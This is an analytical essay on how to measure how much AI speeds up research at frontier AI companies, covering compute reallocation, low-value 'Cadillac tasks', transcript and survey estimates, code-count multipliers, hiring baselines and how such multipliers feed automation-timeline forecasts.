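A company should keep adding compute until the value of another unit falls to its cost. If AI makes labor *K* times as fast, each unit of compute becomes more valuable because there are more ideas to test. Its value returns to the old level only when compute has also grown *K*-fold. This holds for any formula in which multiplying both inputs by some factor speeds up progress by the same factor, so the prediction that the company will increase compute *K*-fold does not depend on Greenblatt's exponents.

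We can calculate the total effect with a rule that Cunningham and colleagues use for feedback loops, which is to multiply the elasticities along each path and then add the results. An elasticity is the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1%. In Greenblatt's formula, a 1% rise in labor directly raises software progress by 0.55%. It also leads the company to add 1% more compute, which raises progress by another 0.45%. The total elasticity is therefore 0.55 + 1 × 0.45, or 1.

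| AI makes labor 4 times as fast | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, compute unchanged | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Total effect, compute also grows 4-fold | 4 | 3 |

If the company responds in this way, a labor acceleration of 2.5 is enough to double overall progress, compared with the 5.3 needed when compute stays fixed. Tadepalli's argument therefore also weakens the inference that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up about tenfold.

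METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli divided that 80% using the 55:45 split between labor and compute. This gives 44% to AI itself and 36% to research compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. The remaining 20% is unexplained, which Tadepalli admits is messy.

METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration is consistent with this account, because research compute could still have grown faster than usual. Denain and Wu describe research compute as also going into generating data and training models that are never released.

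Some of METR's interviews at Anthropic fit Tadepalli's account too. Barlark quotes one researcher as saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" to see which work, and another who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR also expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can add more. Readers can't check that explanation against METR's reasoning because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

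The interviews show that researchers want compute and run many experiments, but they don't show how much Anthropic's research compute grew. Tadepalli infers the growth from what a company in Anthropic's position ought to do, so the argument is only as strong as its assumptions about cost and how quickly the company can adjust.

### When extra chips cost more

Tadepalli assumed that each additional unit of research compute costs the same as the last, but recognized that this is probably false. Anthropic has to buy the extra chips or take them from training and serving customers. A sensible company would first take chips from their least valuable uses, so the cost of each additional chip should rise as it takes more.

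If the cost of the next unit of compute rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI's share of the credit is larger. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if that cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Greenblatt's formula gives the same threshold if the 80% is AI's share of the joint effect of faster labor and added compute. In the split of 44%, 36% and 20%, the joint effect is only 80% of the acceleration, so shares of the joint effect and shares of the acceleration need separate columns.

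| Rise in the cost of the next unit with each doubling of compute | Growth in compute if labor is 4 times as fast | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15-fold | 2.8-fold | 63% | 50% |
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 81% | 64% |

The table suggests that the "below half" part of Tadepalli's conclusion is sensitive to cost increases. With these exponents, an increase of only 15% per doubling brings AI's share of the whole acceleration up to half. The broader claim, that added compute deserves a good part of the credit, holds under much larger cost increases. Even in the last row, compute accounts for almost a fifth of the joint effect.

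Anthropic may also have been unable to reallocate its chips quickly enough. AI's share of the joint effect would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier companies did not constantly reconsider how to allocate their compute. That is a reasonable view of their priorities, but long contracts and delays in building data centers could slow down a company that had already decided to change its allocation.

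A much larger exponent on labor would also give AI a high share, but Tadepalli finds a 90 to 10 split between labor and compute implausible. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, the exponent on labor should be below 0.55, which would reduce AI's share further.

Comments from Anthropic's researchers suggest that labor and compute may also be stronger complements than Greenblatt's formula assumes. In that case, according to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost of compute rises fourfold with every doubling.

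But when inputs are complements, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. In the complements formula from earlier, if labor and compute both rise 4-fold, software progress is 4 times as fast. If the labor increase is counted first, it speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and the added compute supplies the remaining factor of about 2.35. If the compute increase is counted first, it supplies a factor of only 1.5, and the faster labor supplies 2.65. Measured in logarithms, AI's share is 38% in the first order and 70% in the second.

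Removing AI from a company that keeps today's compute gives the higher figure, because the labor removed had plenty of compute to use. Giving AI to the company as it was before it expanded gives the lower one. With a Cobb-Douglas formula, both comparisons give the same figure.

### Credit for the extra compute

Tadepalli charitably suggests that METR's 80% may have credited AI with the effects of the added research compute, since that compute became worth having only once AI arrived. This is also the natural reply to Tadepalli's argument. If Anthropic would not have added the chips without AI, losing AI would eventually mean losing the benefit of those chips too. On this reading, the 80% is AI's total effect and the 44% is its direct effect, so the two figures do not conflict.

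The reply is sound, but only for the compute that the company added *because of* AI. Research compute was growing before AI could help much with research, and some of its recent growth would have happened without AI. Crediting AI with all of that growth would confuse AI's total effect with the effect of returning to an earlier year's compute.

The invented laboratory can show how the three comparisons differ. In 2026, its staff work 4 times as fast as they would without AI, and it has 9 times as much research compute as in 2024. If the cost of compute does not rise, the laboratory without AI would have chosen a quarter as much compute, or 2.25 times the 2024 level.

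| Comparison case for 2026, all without AI | Research compute (2024 = 1) | How many times faster software progress is with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep today's compute | 9 | 2.15 |
| Let the laboratory choose again | 2.25 | 4 |
| Return to 2024's compute | 1 | 5.8 |

The increase from 4 to 5.8 comes from compute that the laboratory would have added without AI, so a multiplier meant to measure AI's contribution should exclude it.

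The difference between 2.15 and 4 would matter to a government considering a limit on research compute. Under such a limit, the staff could still work 4 times as fast, but the laboratory could not add compute to match. Tadepalli concludes that if research compute explains much of the acceleration, the case for restricting it is stronger. The AI Futures Project has proposed caps on both research and training compute.

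### A threshold that leaves out compute

If a threshold counts only AI's direct effect, growing compute can also make research much faster before AI reaches it. In an example Kwa based on Greenblatt's formula, a company's research compute grows 8-fold over two years and its labor acceleration reaches 3.52. The labor acceleration alone doubles the pace of software progress, since 3.52^0.55 is 2. The added compute multiplies that pace by 8^0.45, or about 2.55. Together they make research about 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's direct effect reaches 2.

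Kwa's choice of 8 is slightly conservative, since he estimates that compute currently grows 3-fold a year, or 9-fold over two years. He applies the factor of 2 to the company's research. For AI's direct effect to double *overall* progress, labor would have to reach 5.3, and software progress would be about 6.4 times as fast (2.5 × 2.55).

The 5.1 figure leaves out the growing difficulty of research, which would probably offset part of the 8-fold increase, so the models would improve less than 5.1 times as fast. But Kwa's central point holds, because research can speed up a great deal without crossing a threshold that subtracts all the growth in compute.

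Anthropic's July policy does not clearly subtract that growth in compute. A large enough increase in compute would help the company double its fastest earlier pace. In Kwa's example, AI's direct effect accounts for about 43% of the acceleration, measured in logarithms, which someone could call "substantial", as the policy requires. However, if the pace Anthropic expects already allows for 8 times the compute, the threshold rises with compute.

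### Chips that run AI instead of experiments

The direct effect holds research compute at today's level, but some of that compute is for running AI. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of compute for running AI could become a bottleneck. An AI that could do excellent research adds little if the company has enough compute to run only a few copies. Running more copies takes chips away from the experiments those copies propose, unless the company finds extra chips for them, as Forethought's imaginary company did.

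If we remove AI from the company, we could leave the chips that ran it idle or return them to experiments. Suppose a company uses a fifth of its research compute to run AI, and this makes its staff 4 times as fast. If the chips are left idle, experiment compute is the same with and without AI, and the direct effect is 2.15. If the company without AI could use every chip for experiments, the direct effect is 4^0.55 × 0.8^0.45, or about 1.94.

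The lower figure is the better measure of what the company gains from AI, because it subtracts the experiments that AI displaced. Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier of 2.3 does not account for the computing the model used to choose experiments, because the 40-hour limit covered only the chip that ran them. The omission probably matters little at that scale, because the best model cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts. It could matter more in a company that runs thousands of AI researchers.

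Growth in the share of compute used to run AI is hard to interpret without knowing the starting share. A 100-fold rise in the share used for internal coding takes almost nothing from experiments if it goes from 0.01% to 1%. If it goes from 0.5% to 50%, experiments lose half their chips, and a fourfold gain in labor speeds up software progress by a factor of only about 1.6.

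## What staff and work would have been without AI

Holding a company's chips fixed doesn't determine what its staff would have done with them. Without AI, the company would have skipped many of last week's tasks, moved people to other jobs and hired differently, and each of these adjustments would have made up for part of the missing AI. The current-work speedup leaves them out because it assumes that staff would have done last week's work by hand.

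### One working day, three speedups

METR (2026) illustrates the problem with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and changing code. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. With the same split of hours, the engineer now finishes four documents and eight code changes.

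A day's work from before AI would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. A day's work done with AI would take twelve hours without it instead of eight, so the current-work speedup is 1.5. The increase in the day's value differs from both speedups. If that value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41. The gaps between these three figures widen if a code change used to take five hours and now takes one.

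| Measure | AI makes code changes 2 times as fast | AI makes code changes 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on the old day's work | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Increase in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Current-work speedup | 1.5 | 3 |

A speedup measured on the work staff did before AI is too low because it ignores the chance to do more of the tasks AI has made faster. A speedup measured on the work they do now is too high because an engineer without AI would never have attempted so much code. Price indices have the same problem. When coffee gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so an index based on last year's shopping list understates their gain and one based on this year's list overstates it.

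This ordering holds only if people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. METR warns that it can reverse if they don't, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how much AI helped them.

Serial labor acceleration belongs with the increase in value, because the sped-up staff in that comparison can choose their own work. A reader of the Redwood Research essay preferred this measure to the current-work speedup for that reason, but thought it imperfect because even very fast people would write less code by hand than ordinary people write with AI, and would spend the time on something else. The work would differ, but the indifference question only requires the two companies to be equally productive.

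### Tasks done only because AI made them cheap

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a small tool for exploring data. Building it takes 1 hour with AI and would take 20 hours without, and the tool helps the project as much as 2 hours of the researcher's ordinary work. The speedup is 20 when measured by time but 2 when measured by value, because the researcher would otherwise have spent that hour on ordinary work and got half as much out of it.

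A few such tools can greatly raise the current-work speedup for a week. If the researcher builds ten of them and spends the other 30 hours on work that AI does not affect, the week's work would have taken 230 hours by hand, so the current-work speedup is 5.75. That work is worth as much as 50 hours of ordinary work, which is a factor of 1.25. The speedup on the researcher's old work is 1.

People at METR use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work they take on only because AI has made it easier. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that the current-work speedup can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor when people do a lot of work they never did before. One of them began building personal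 apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first try. Earlier tools had also reduced the effort, but not by enough to make the apps worth building. They see the fact that he had built almost none before as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the effort they required.

If nobody built the tool when it took 20 hours by hand, it was presumably worth less than 20 hours of work. If people build it now that it takes 1 hour with AI, it is presumably worth at least 1 hour. Any value in between fits their behavior, so someone has to judge how useful the tool was, because time records don't show whether it was trivial or worth 19 hours of work.

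The judgment is hard in one of Anthropic's examples. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. By that estimate, the current-work speedup would be 48 even if supervising the fixes took the engineer all of April. But Anthropic says this work would not have happened otherwise, and fewer interface errors may help customers more than they help research.

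The problem remains when work is sorted into categories. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks about 5 times as fast. They weighted the tasks by how common they were before AI, which should make the estimate too low, but METR suspects it is too high because each category contains many different jobs. For example, people who translate documents may give Claude the paragraphs it handles well, which would then be counted as typical of all translation.

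### Estimating the speedup from transcripts

Records of people working with AI could replace some of the trials that developers now refuse to join. METR tested this on 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each person, METR divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it with AI.

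The study measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window only once even if several sessions were running. This can miss longer stretches of reading results without typing. To estimate the time without AI, one language model summarized each transcript and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results. The second model was instructed to count failed work, abandoned work and setting up agents as zero.

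Estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across people. The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running several agents may be a better way to work, or it may just produce more low-value output, and the transcripts do not show which.

METR treats the figures as soft upper bounds. Its staff made their own time estimates for 34 transcripts, and the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, but mostly too long. Several staff also estimated their own speedup at the end of a working day, and every estimate was below the figure calculated from their transcripts.

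The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code, such as meetings, so the speedup over a whole working day was probably smaller. Cadillac tasks, which people would have skipped without AI, inflate the figures further. One person reviewed eight finished pieces of work and judged that three and a half would not have existed without AI. Those three and a half made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Suppose the same share applied to someone whose 40 hours of work with AI would have taken 200 hours by hand. About 94 of the 200 hours would be for tasks the person would have skipped. If AI sped up all the work equally, those tasks took about 19 hours with AI, and in the worst case they were worth no more than that. The total value would be 106 + 19 = 125 hours, and the speedup would fall from 5 to 3.1. A correction based on eight pieces of work is very rough,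 but it shows that even a fairly extreme share of low-value work would not cancel a large speedup.

### Asking about value

The other approach is to ask people about value directly. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers gave median answers of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers, and they answered between February and April.

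Three questions were about value. One was how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The third was what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

The answers did not fit together as METR expected. The fraction should have been roughly one divided by the answer in months, but it was noticeably different. The number of copies should have been larger than the answer in months, because several people cannot divide a job perfectly, but it was not clearly larger. The question about copies is a personal version of parallel labor acceleration, so the result suggests that many people do not distinguish more staff from faster staff when they answer.

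METR had also expected a larger gap between speed and value. If a researcher spends four hours of a forty-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, their current-work speedup is 3.9 even if AI helps with nothing else. A median of 3 may mean that such projects are less common than METR thought, or that respondents left them out when they judged their speed.

On one of the value questions, the median respondent reported a factor of 2 for March 2026, remembered 1.3 for March 2025 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value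 questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

These details also help interpret the multiplier of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since explained that it polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. They compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Taken literally, this comparison covers old work, which should give the lowest of the three measures, so the gain in value would have been larger than 4.

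Respondents to Anthropic's surveys probably did not answer that way. METR guesses that they think about the tasks they do now, which would make the 4 too high as a measure of value. Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers, who are used to deciding what a tool is worth to a team.

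### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

Kwa's estimate for Anthropic is based on a count of code rather than anyone's impression. His simple formula takes the square root of the 8-fold increase in code because it assumes researchers used to spend half their time coding. The result measures value, as does the middle row of the table for METR's engineer. That engineer's code output rises 2-fold in one case and 5-fold in the other, for which the same formula gives √2 = 1.41 and √5 = 2.24.

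The formula is exact for one particular assumption about how well code can replace other work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking and experiments to go with it. When *σ* is high, extra code makes up for a shortage of them. The simple formula has *σ* = 1. For other values close to 1, Kwa derives an approximation:

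ln *U* ≈ *β* ln *M* + *β*(1 − *β*) × [½(ln *M*)² − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1)

As before, *U* is the increase in a researcher's output, *M* is the increase in code, and *β* is the share of time spent coding before AI. The last term corrects the simple formula for substitution. It disappears when the expression in square brackets is zero, which happens when ln *M* = 2, or *M* is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is so close to this that raising *σ* by 1 changes *U* by only about 2%. When code is a poor substitute for other work, the extra code is worth less, but the hours that researchers move out of coding make up for most of that loss.

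The code count also rules out some values of *σ*. If code were useless without a fixed amount of other work to match it, code output could at most have doubled, however good the AI was. With *σ* = 0.3, each hour of coding would have to be about 114 times as productive, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. He therefore puts *σ* at 0.5 or more. Anthropic could narrow the range by recording how its researchers spend their time, since coding would take up about 17% of it if *σ* is 0.5 and 83% if *σ* is 2.

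All this assumes that people divide their time to get the most research done. They may instead write more code because coding with AI is fun, in which case the extra code is worth less than the formula implies.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how much of the added code is useful. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use it (range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's who disagrees with him about how much one metric can show, suggests a larger correction. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold.

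Kwa's full equations give these results for the three cases:

| Increase in useful code | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Rush is right that his correction would bring the multiplier well below 2 for any value of *σ*. The corrections also move *M* away from 7.4, which makes the estimate somewhat more sensitive to the assumption about substitution.

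Kwa has a good reply about the length of the code. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Since the newer models do not seem much wordier than the older ones, most of the later rise must be additional code that does something. But this does not answer Rush's point about value, because people could have used the better models to write more programs they hardly needed.

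Kwa's lower range of about 2.3 to 2.7 already allows for some low-value code. In that version of the model, for example, if routine code is 27 times as fast to write with AI, important code is only 3 times as fast. He also sets a minimum value for the least useful code. Most of his colleagues get a speedup of less than 25 on it and still choose to write it, so what they could write by hand in an hour should be worth at least a 25th as much as an hour of work on core code. This minimum is low, and it again depends on people choosing their work well.

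The count of contributors could also distort the average. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. Suppose 50 regular programmers write 100 lines a day each and 50 occasional ones write 10. The average is 55. If the occasional programmers stopped, the average would rise to 100, an apparent speedup of 1.8, though nobody had written more code. If AI led 50 salespeople to try programming, the average would fall. Kwa thinks a large fall in the number of occasional programmers is unlikely, while Rush worries more about which people the figure covers. Anthropic also writes code for its products, and a large increase in product code would not speed up research.

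A multiplier above 2 is plausible on this evidence but not firmly established. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by sampling its old and new code, removing what is redundant, and asking its users which programs they would miss.

### More people or faster people

Parallel labor acceleration is the increase in staff a company would need to make up for losing its AI. It assumes that the new staff would have the same skills as the current staff and know the company equally well. Redwood Research considers it much less useful than a serial labor acceleration of the same size.

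In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why doubling the number of researchers less than doubles research output. Two teams that discover the same method have produced only one method, whereas two factories making the same product can make twice as much of it. Some research steps must also wait for earlier ones. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The more people work on a problem, the more effort it takes to divide up the work and combine the results.

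People who work faster avoid most of the problems of adding staff. Someone working at 4 times the usual speed doesn't duplicate anyone's work or have to brief three more colleagues, and reaches each next step sooner unless that step has to wait for a chip.

Suppose that multiplying the staff by *n* is as useful as making the existing staff √*n* times as fast. Serial labor accelerations of 2 and 4 are then equivalent to parallel ones of 4 and 16. Trammell argues that no such formula can hold however large *n* gets, because today's tools limit how many people can work on a problem at once. If AI's help exceeded what any number of unaided people could provide, the parallel labor acceleration would be infinite, while the serial one could still be finite.

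*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company with fewer researchers and less time than today's companies, but the same total computing power. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many more and much faster researchers to make much more. This inference is stronger for researchers' speed than for their number. If Trammell is right about the limit, losing most of its researchers could greatly slow a company's progress, even though adding the same number would speed it up very little.

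The same distinction applies when companies count their agents' work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). This figure measures the volume of work, not the speedup. Even if an agent's workday were as good as a person's, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 4.1 times its staff, which under the square-root rule would only about double its speed. If many of the agents were working on Cadillac tasks, the speedup would be smaller.

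### Whom the company would have hired

In reality, a company could not hire people who already knew it as well as its staff do. It would have to find new people, train them and have senior staff check their work. Claims about how AI companies would have done this without AI rest almost entirely on reasoning, whereas trials and transcript studies have at least examined how much time AI saves on tasks.

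AI seems most likely to replace junior staff. Anthropic says that its new employees typically carry out tasks someone else has specified, more experienced ones are given a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. In mid-2026 it reported that Claude could do much of the first two kinds of work but was still much weaker at choosing goals.

AI can change whom a company hires, but most baselines hold the staff fixed. Suppose a team of two senior and eight junior researchers would produce 10 results a year without AI, and the two seniors alone would produce 2. With AI, the company hires only the seniors, who produce 10 results a year. The multiplier is 5 compared with the same two people without AI, but 1 compared with the team the company would otherwise have hired. It is 1 in the second case because AI has saved eight salaries without making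 research faster.

Serial labor acceleration also takes the current staff as given, so it would be 5 in this example. That number is a fair measure of how much the company now depends on AI, but it overstates how much faster research goes because AI exists. If the company had kept the juniors and produced 15 results, the multiplier over the full team without AI would be 1.5.

Senior judgment is harder to replace. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged that Mythos Preview had suggested a better next step in 64% of these cases. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two sets are not a fair sample of research decisions, but the results suggest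 that in April 2026 AI was more useful for catching senior people's mistakes than for replacing them.

If judgment is scarce, it soon limits the gains from faster junior work. Anthropic reports that human review of code had become a bottleneck, and that its staff had far more new ideas than the company could pursue. Without AI, senior staff would have fewer drafts to review and could give each one more attention, but they would spend more time training and supervising juniors. Nobody has published a measurement of the net effect.

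Public hiring figures give no sign that AI companies have stopped needing people. In 2023, before coding agents, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026), so it had grown nearly threefold a year on average since the end of 2023. OpenAI had 749 open positions on August 21, 2026, according to a website that tracks job postings (FirstIn, *OpenAI hiring trends*, 2026), though an open position is not a hire, and some of the postings were more than two years old.

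These totals do not separate juniors from seniors or researchers from salespeople, so they don't rule out AI replacing junior researchers. They do show that Anthropic was growing very quickly before AI could do much of its research, so a good part of its later growth would probably have happened without AI. If its research staff grew as fast as the company, that staff was almost 18 times as large in 2026 as at the end of 2023. Under the square-root rule, that growth alone would produce a speedup of about 4.2. Anyone comparing Anthropic's output in those two years would therefore credit AI with a large effect that came from hiring.

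It is less clear whether Anthropic would have hired more people or fewer without AI's help in research. It could have hired more to make up for the missing help. EconoTimes reports that its personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were $3.2 billion, less than a fifth of its $16.3 billion in revenue. But weaker models would have brought in less revenue, and a shortage of people able to do frontier research may have limited hiring more than money did.

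### If rivals keep their AI

That limit on talent depends on whether one company loses its AI or every company does. Suppose ten companies employ 1,000 researchers each, and each would need four times the staff to make up for losing AI. If only one lost AI, it would need 3,000 more researchers and could try to recruit them from the 9,000 at its rivals. If all ten lost it, they would need 30,000 more in total, and they would mostly raise salaries by bidding against each other.

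A single company without AI would also find it hard to recruit and keep researchers. The developers who turned down METR's follow-up trial did so because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, and researchers at a company with no AI could move to one that had it. The company might lose its best people first, because they would have the most offers.

A company that lost AI would also benefit from rivals that kept it, because companies learn from each other's published methods and from people who change jobs. Suppose half of a company's software progress comes from its own research and half from ideas from elsewhere, and AI doubles the pace of both. If only that company lost AI, its own research would return to the old pace, but ideas from elsewhere would still arrive twice as fast. Its overall progress would fall from 2 to 1.5 times the old pace, so the multiplier would be 2 ÷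 1.5, or about 1.33. If the whole field lost AI, progress would fall to the old pace, and the multiplier would be 2.

Competition would also change the work. A company that was falling behind might give up long-term research and copy its rivals' released models, a shortcut that would not exist if the whole field lacked AI. Redwood Research defined its measures for one company and did not specify whether the others have AI, so two employees could answer the indifference question with different assumptions about rivals. Fairly simple reasoning gives the direction of these effects, but their size is unknown because no frontier company has given up AI while its rivals kept it.

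## Which baseline a forecast needs

A forecaster can use a research speedup multiplier in two ways. The first is to judge how close AI is to automating research. If AI already makes staff several times as fast, it may not be far from doing the work without them. The second is to speed up a projected trend. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, an advance that once took two years should now take one. The two uses need different baselines, and a multiplier that suits one can give a badly wrong date when used for the other.

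### A sign of how close automation is

The first use needs a no-AI baseline, or a fixed-date baseline from before AI was much help, because the forecaster has to compare today's multiplier with the multiplier at full automation. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made such a comparison for the AI Futures Project. They were forecasting the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model is

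months until arrival = *d* × log₂[(*U*₁ − 1) ÷ (*U*₀ − 1)]

where *U*₀ is the coding speedup today, *U*₁ is the speedup an Automated Coder would give, and *d* is the number of months in which the excess over 1 doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for *U*₀, 20 for *U*₁ and 5 months for *d*. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

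If the 2 had come from a comparison with the previous year's tools, the forecast date would be too late. Suppose those tools already made coders 1.5 times as fast as they would be with no AI. The full speedup would then be 3 and the excess would be 2 instead of 1, so one of the doublings would already have happened and the date would move five months earlier. The choice of base year matters here because the model subtracts 1 from the multiplier and uses a fixed target of 20. It would cancel out in a ratio of one year's multiplier to another's.

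The inputs are rough. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's follow-up trial, as something like a lower bound on today's speedup. He also considered the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labor as a whole. The growth rate came mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's usual trend lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

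Lifland and colleagues argued that the growth rate could be right even if employees exaggerate, as long as the exaggeration hasn't grown much. That is true if employees inflate the excess by a constant factor. But if they inflate the whole multiplier by a fifth, the multiplier actually rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and the excess doubled every 1.2 months. The present level would then be lower than reported and the growth faster.

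Greenblatt's April 2026 forecast, in a Redwood Research essay, also used the multiplier as a sign of how close AI was to two milestones. He gave a tentative median for each, and the median he would adopt if he came to believe that Anthropic had a serial labor acceleration of 4. One of the milestones, "AI R&D parity", is roughly the point where AI matches people at AI research as a whole.

| Greenblatt's median, in years from April 2026 | At the time | If the 4 were true |
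|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 4 | 1.3 |
| AI R&D parity | 5 | 2.5 |

Faster progress alone would not move the dates this far. His own estimate of the labor acceleration is 1.55, which makes overall progress 1.18 times as fast under his production function. An acceleration of 4 makes it 1.75 times as fast. The second pace is 1.48 times the first, which would cut four years to 2.7. That is probably too large a cut, because a four-year forecast would already have allowed for AI's help to grow.

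Greenblatt said that almost all of the change would come from learning that AI was further along than he had realized, and very little from expecting faster progress. His numbers fit this explanation. Expecting much faster progress should have narrowed the gap between the two medians, but the gap is 1 year in the first column and 1.2 years in the second.

A multiplier for the pace of progress is a poorer sign of closeness because it lags. The models that helped build Mythos Preview were weaker than it was. Anthropic's system card played down the risk on this basis, arguing that if AI had caused the recent acceleration, an earlier model was responsible. Greenblatt thought this was backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, Mythos Preview should cause a larger one.

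### Counting the same speedup twice

A multiplier applied to a trend has to refer to the same period and the same measure as that trend. Suppose a milestone is 30 points away on a capability index, and AI has raised the rate of progress from 15 points a year to 30.

| Calculation | Points a year | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace, without AI's help | 15 | 2 years |
| Old pace × 2 | 30 | 1 year |
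| Current pace | 30 | 1 year |
| Current pace × 2 | 60 | 6 months |

The last row is wrong because multiplying the current pace by 2 counts AI's help twice. The 2 is the ratio of the current pace to the old one, so the current pace already includes the speedup. A forecaster can multiply the old pace by 2 or use the current pace as it is.

The mistake is harder to notice when one trend line covers both periods, because the line doesn't show that AI had any effect on it. If progress ran at 15 points a year for eighteen months and then at 30 points a year for twelve months, a line through the start and end points rises 21 points a year. Doubling that rate counts part of AI's help twice. It gives 42 points a year and puts the milestone about eight and a half months away.

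Progress could still reach the milestone in less than a year if AI's help keeps growing. Suppose that after six months, AI's factor over the old pace rises from 2 to 3. The new pace is 15 × 3, or 45 points a year, which is also the current pace of 30 multiplied by 3 ÷ 2. The first six months cover 15 points and the next four cover the rest, so progress reaches the milestone in ten months. A forecaster who starts from the current pace should multiply it only by the *further* increase in AI's factor. Cotra was therefore not double-counting when "naively" extrapolating to superintelligence within a year, because that extrapolation assumes the acceleration compounds.

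Measures of staff speed don't belong in this calculation. The speedup of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported would turn 15 points a year into 180, although METR found that progress had only about doubled. A forecaster also needs to check whether AI helped enough to have caused the trend, as Todd did in the spring of 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two, or three times the usual pace. But a realistic labor speedup of about 1.6 would raise the overall pace only about 1.2 times, and Mythos Preview's developers had been working with its weaker predecessors. Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was a more likely explanation, and forecast an intelligence explosion in three to four years if the trends continued and in one to two if they accelerated.

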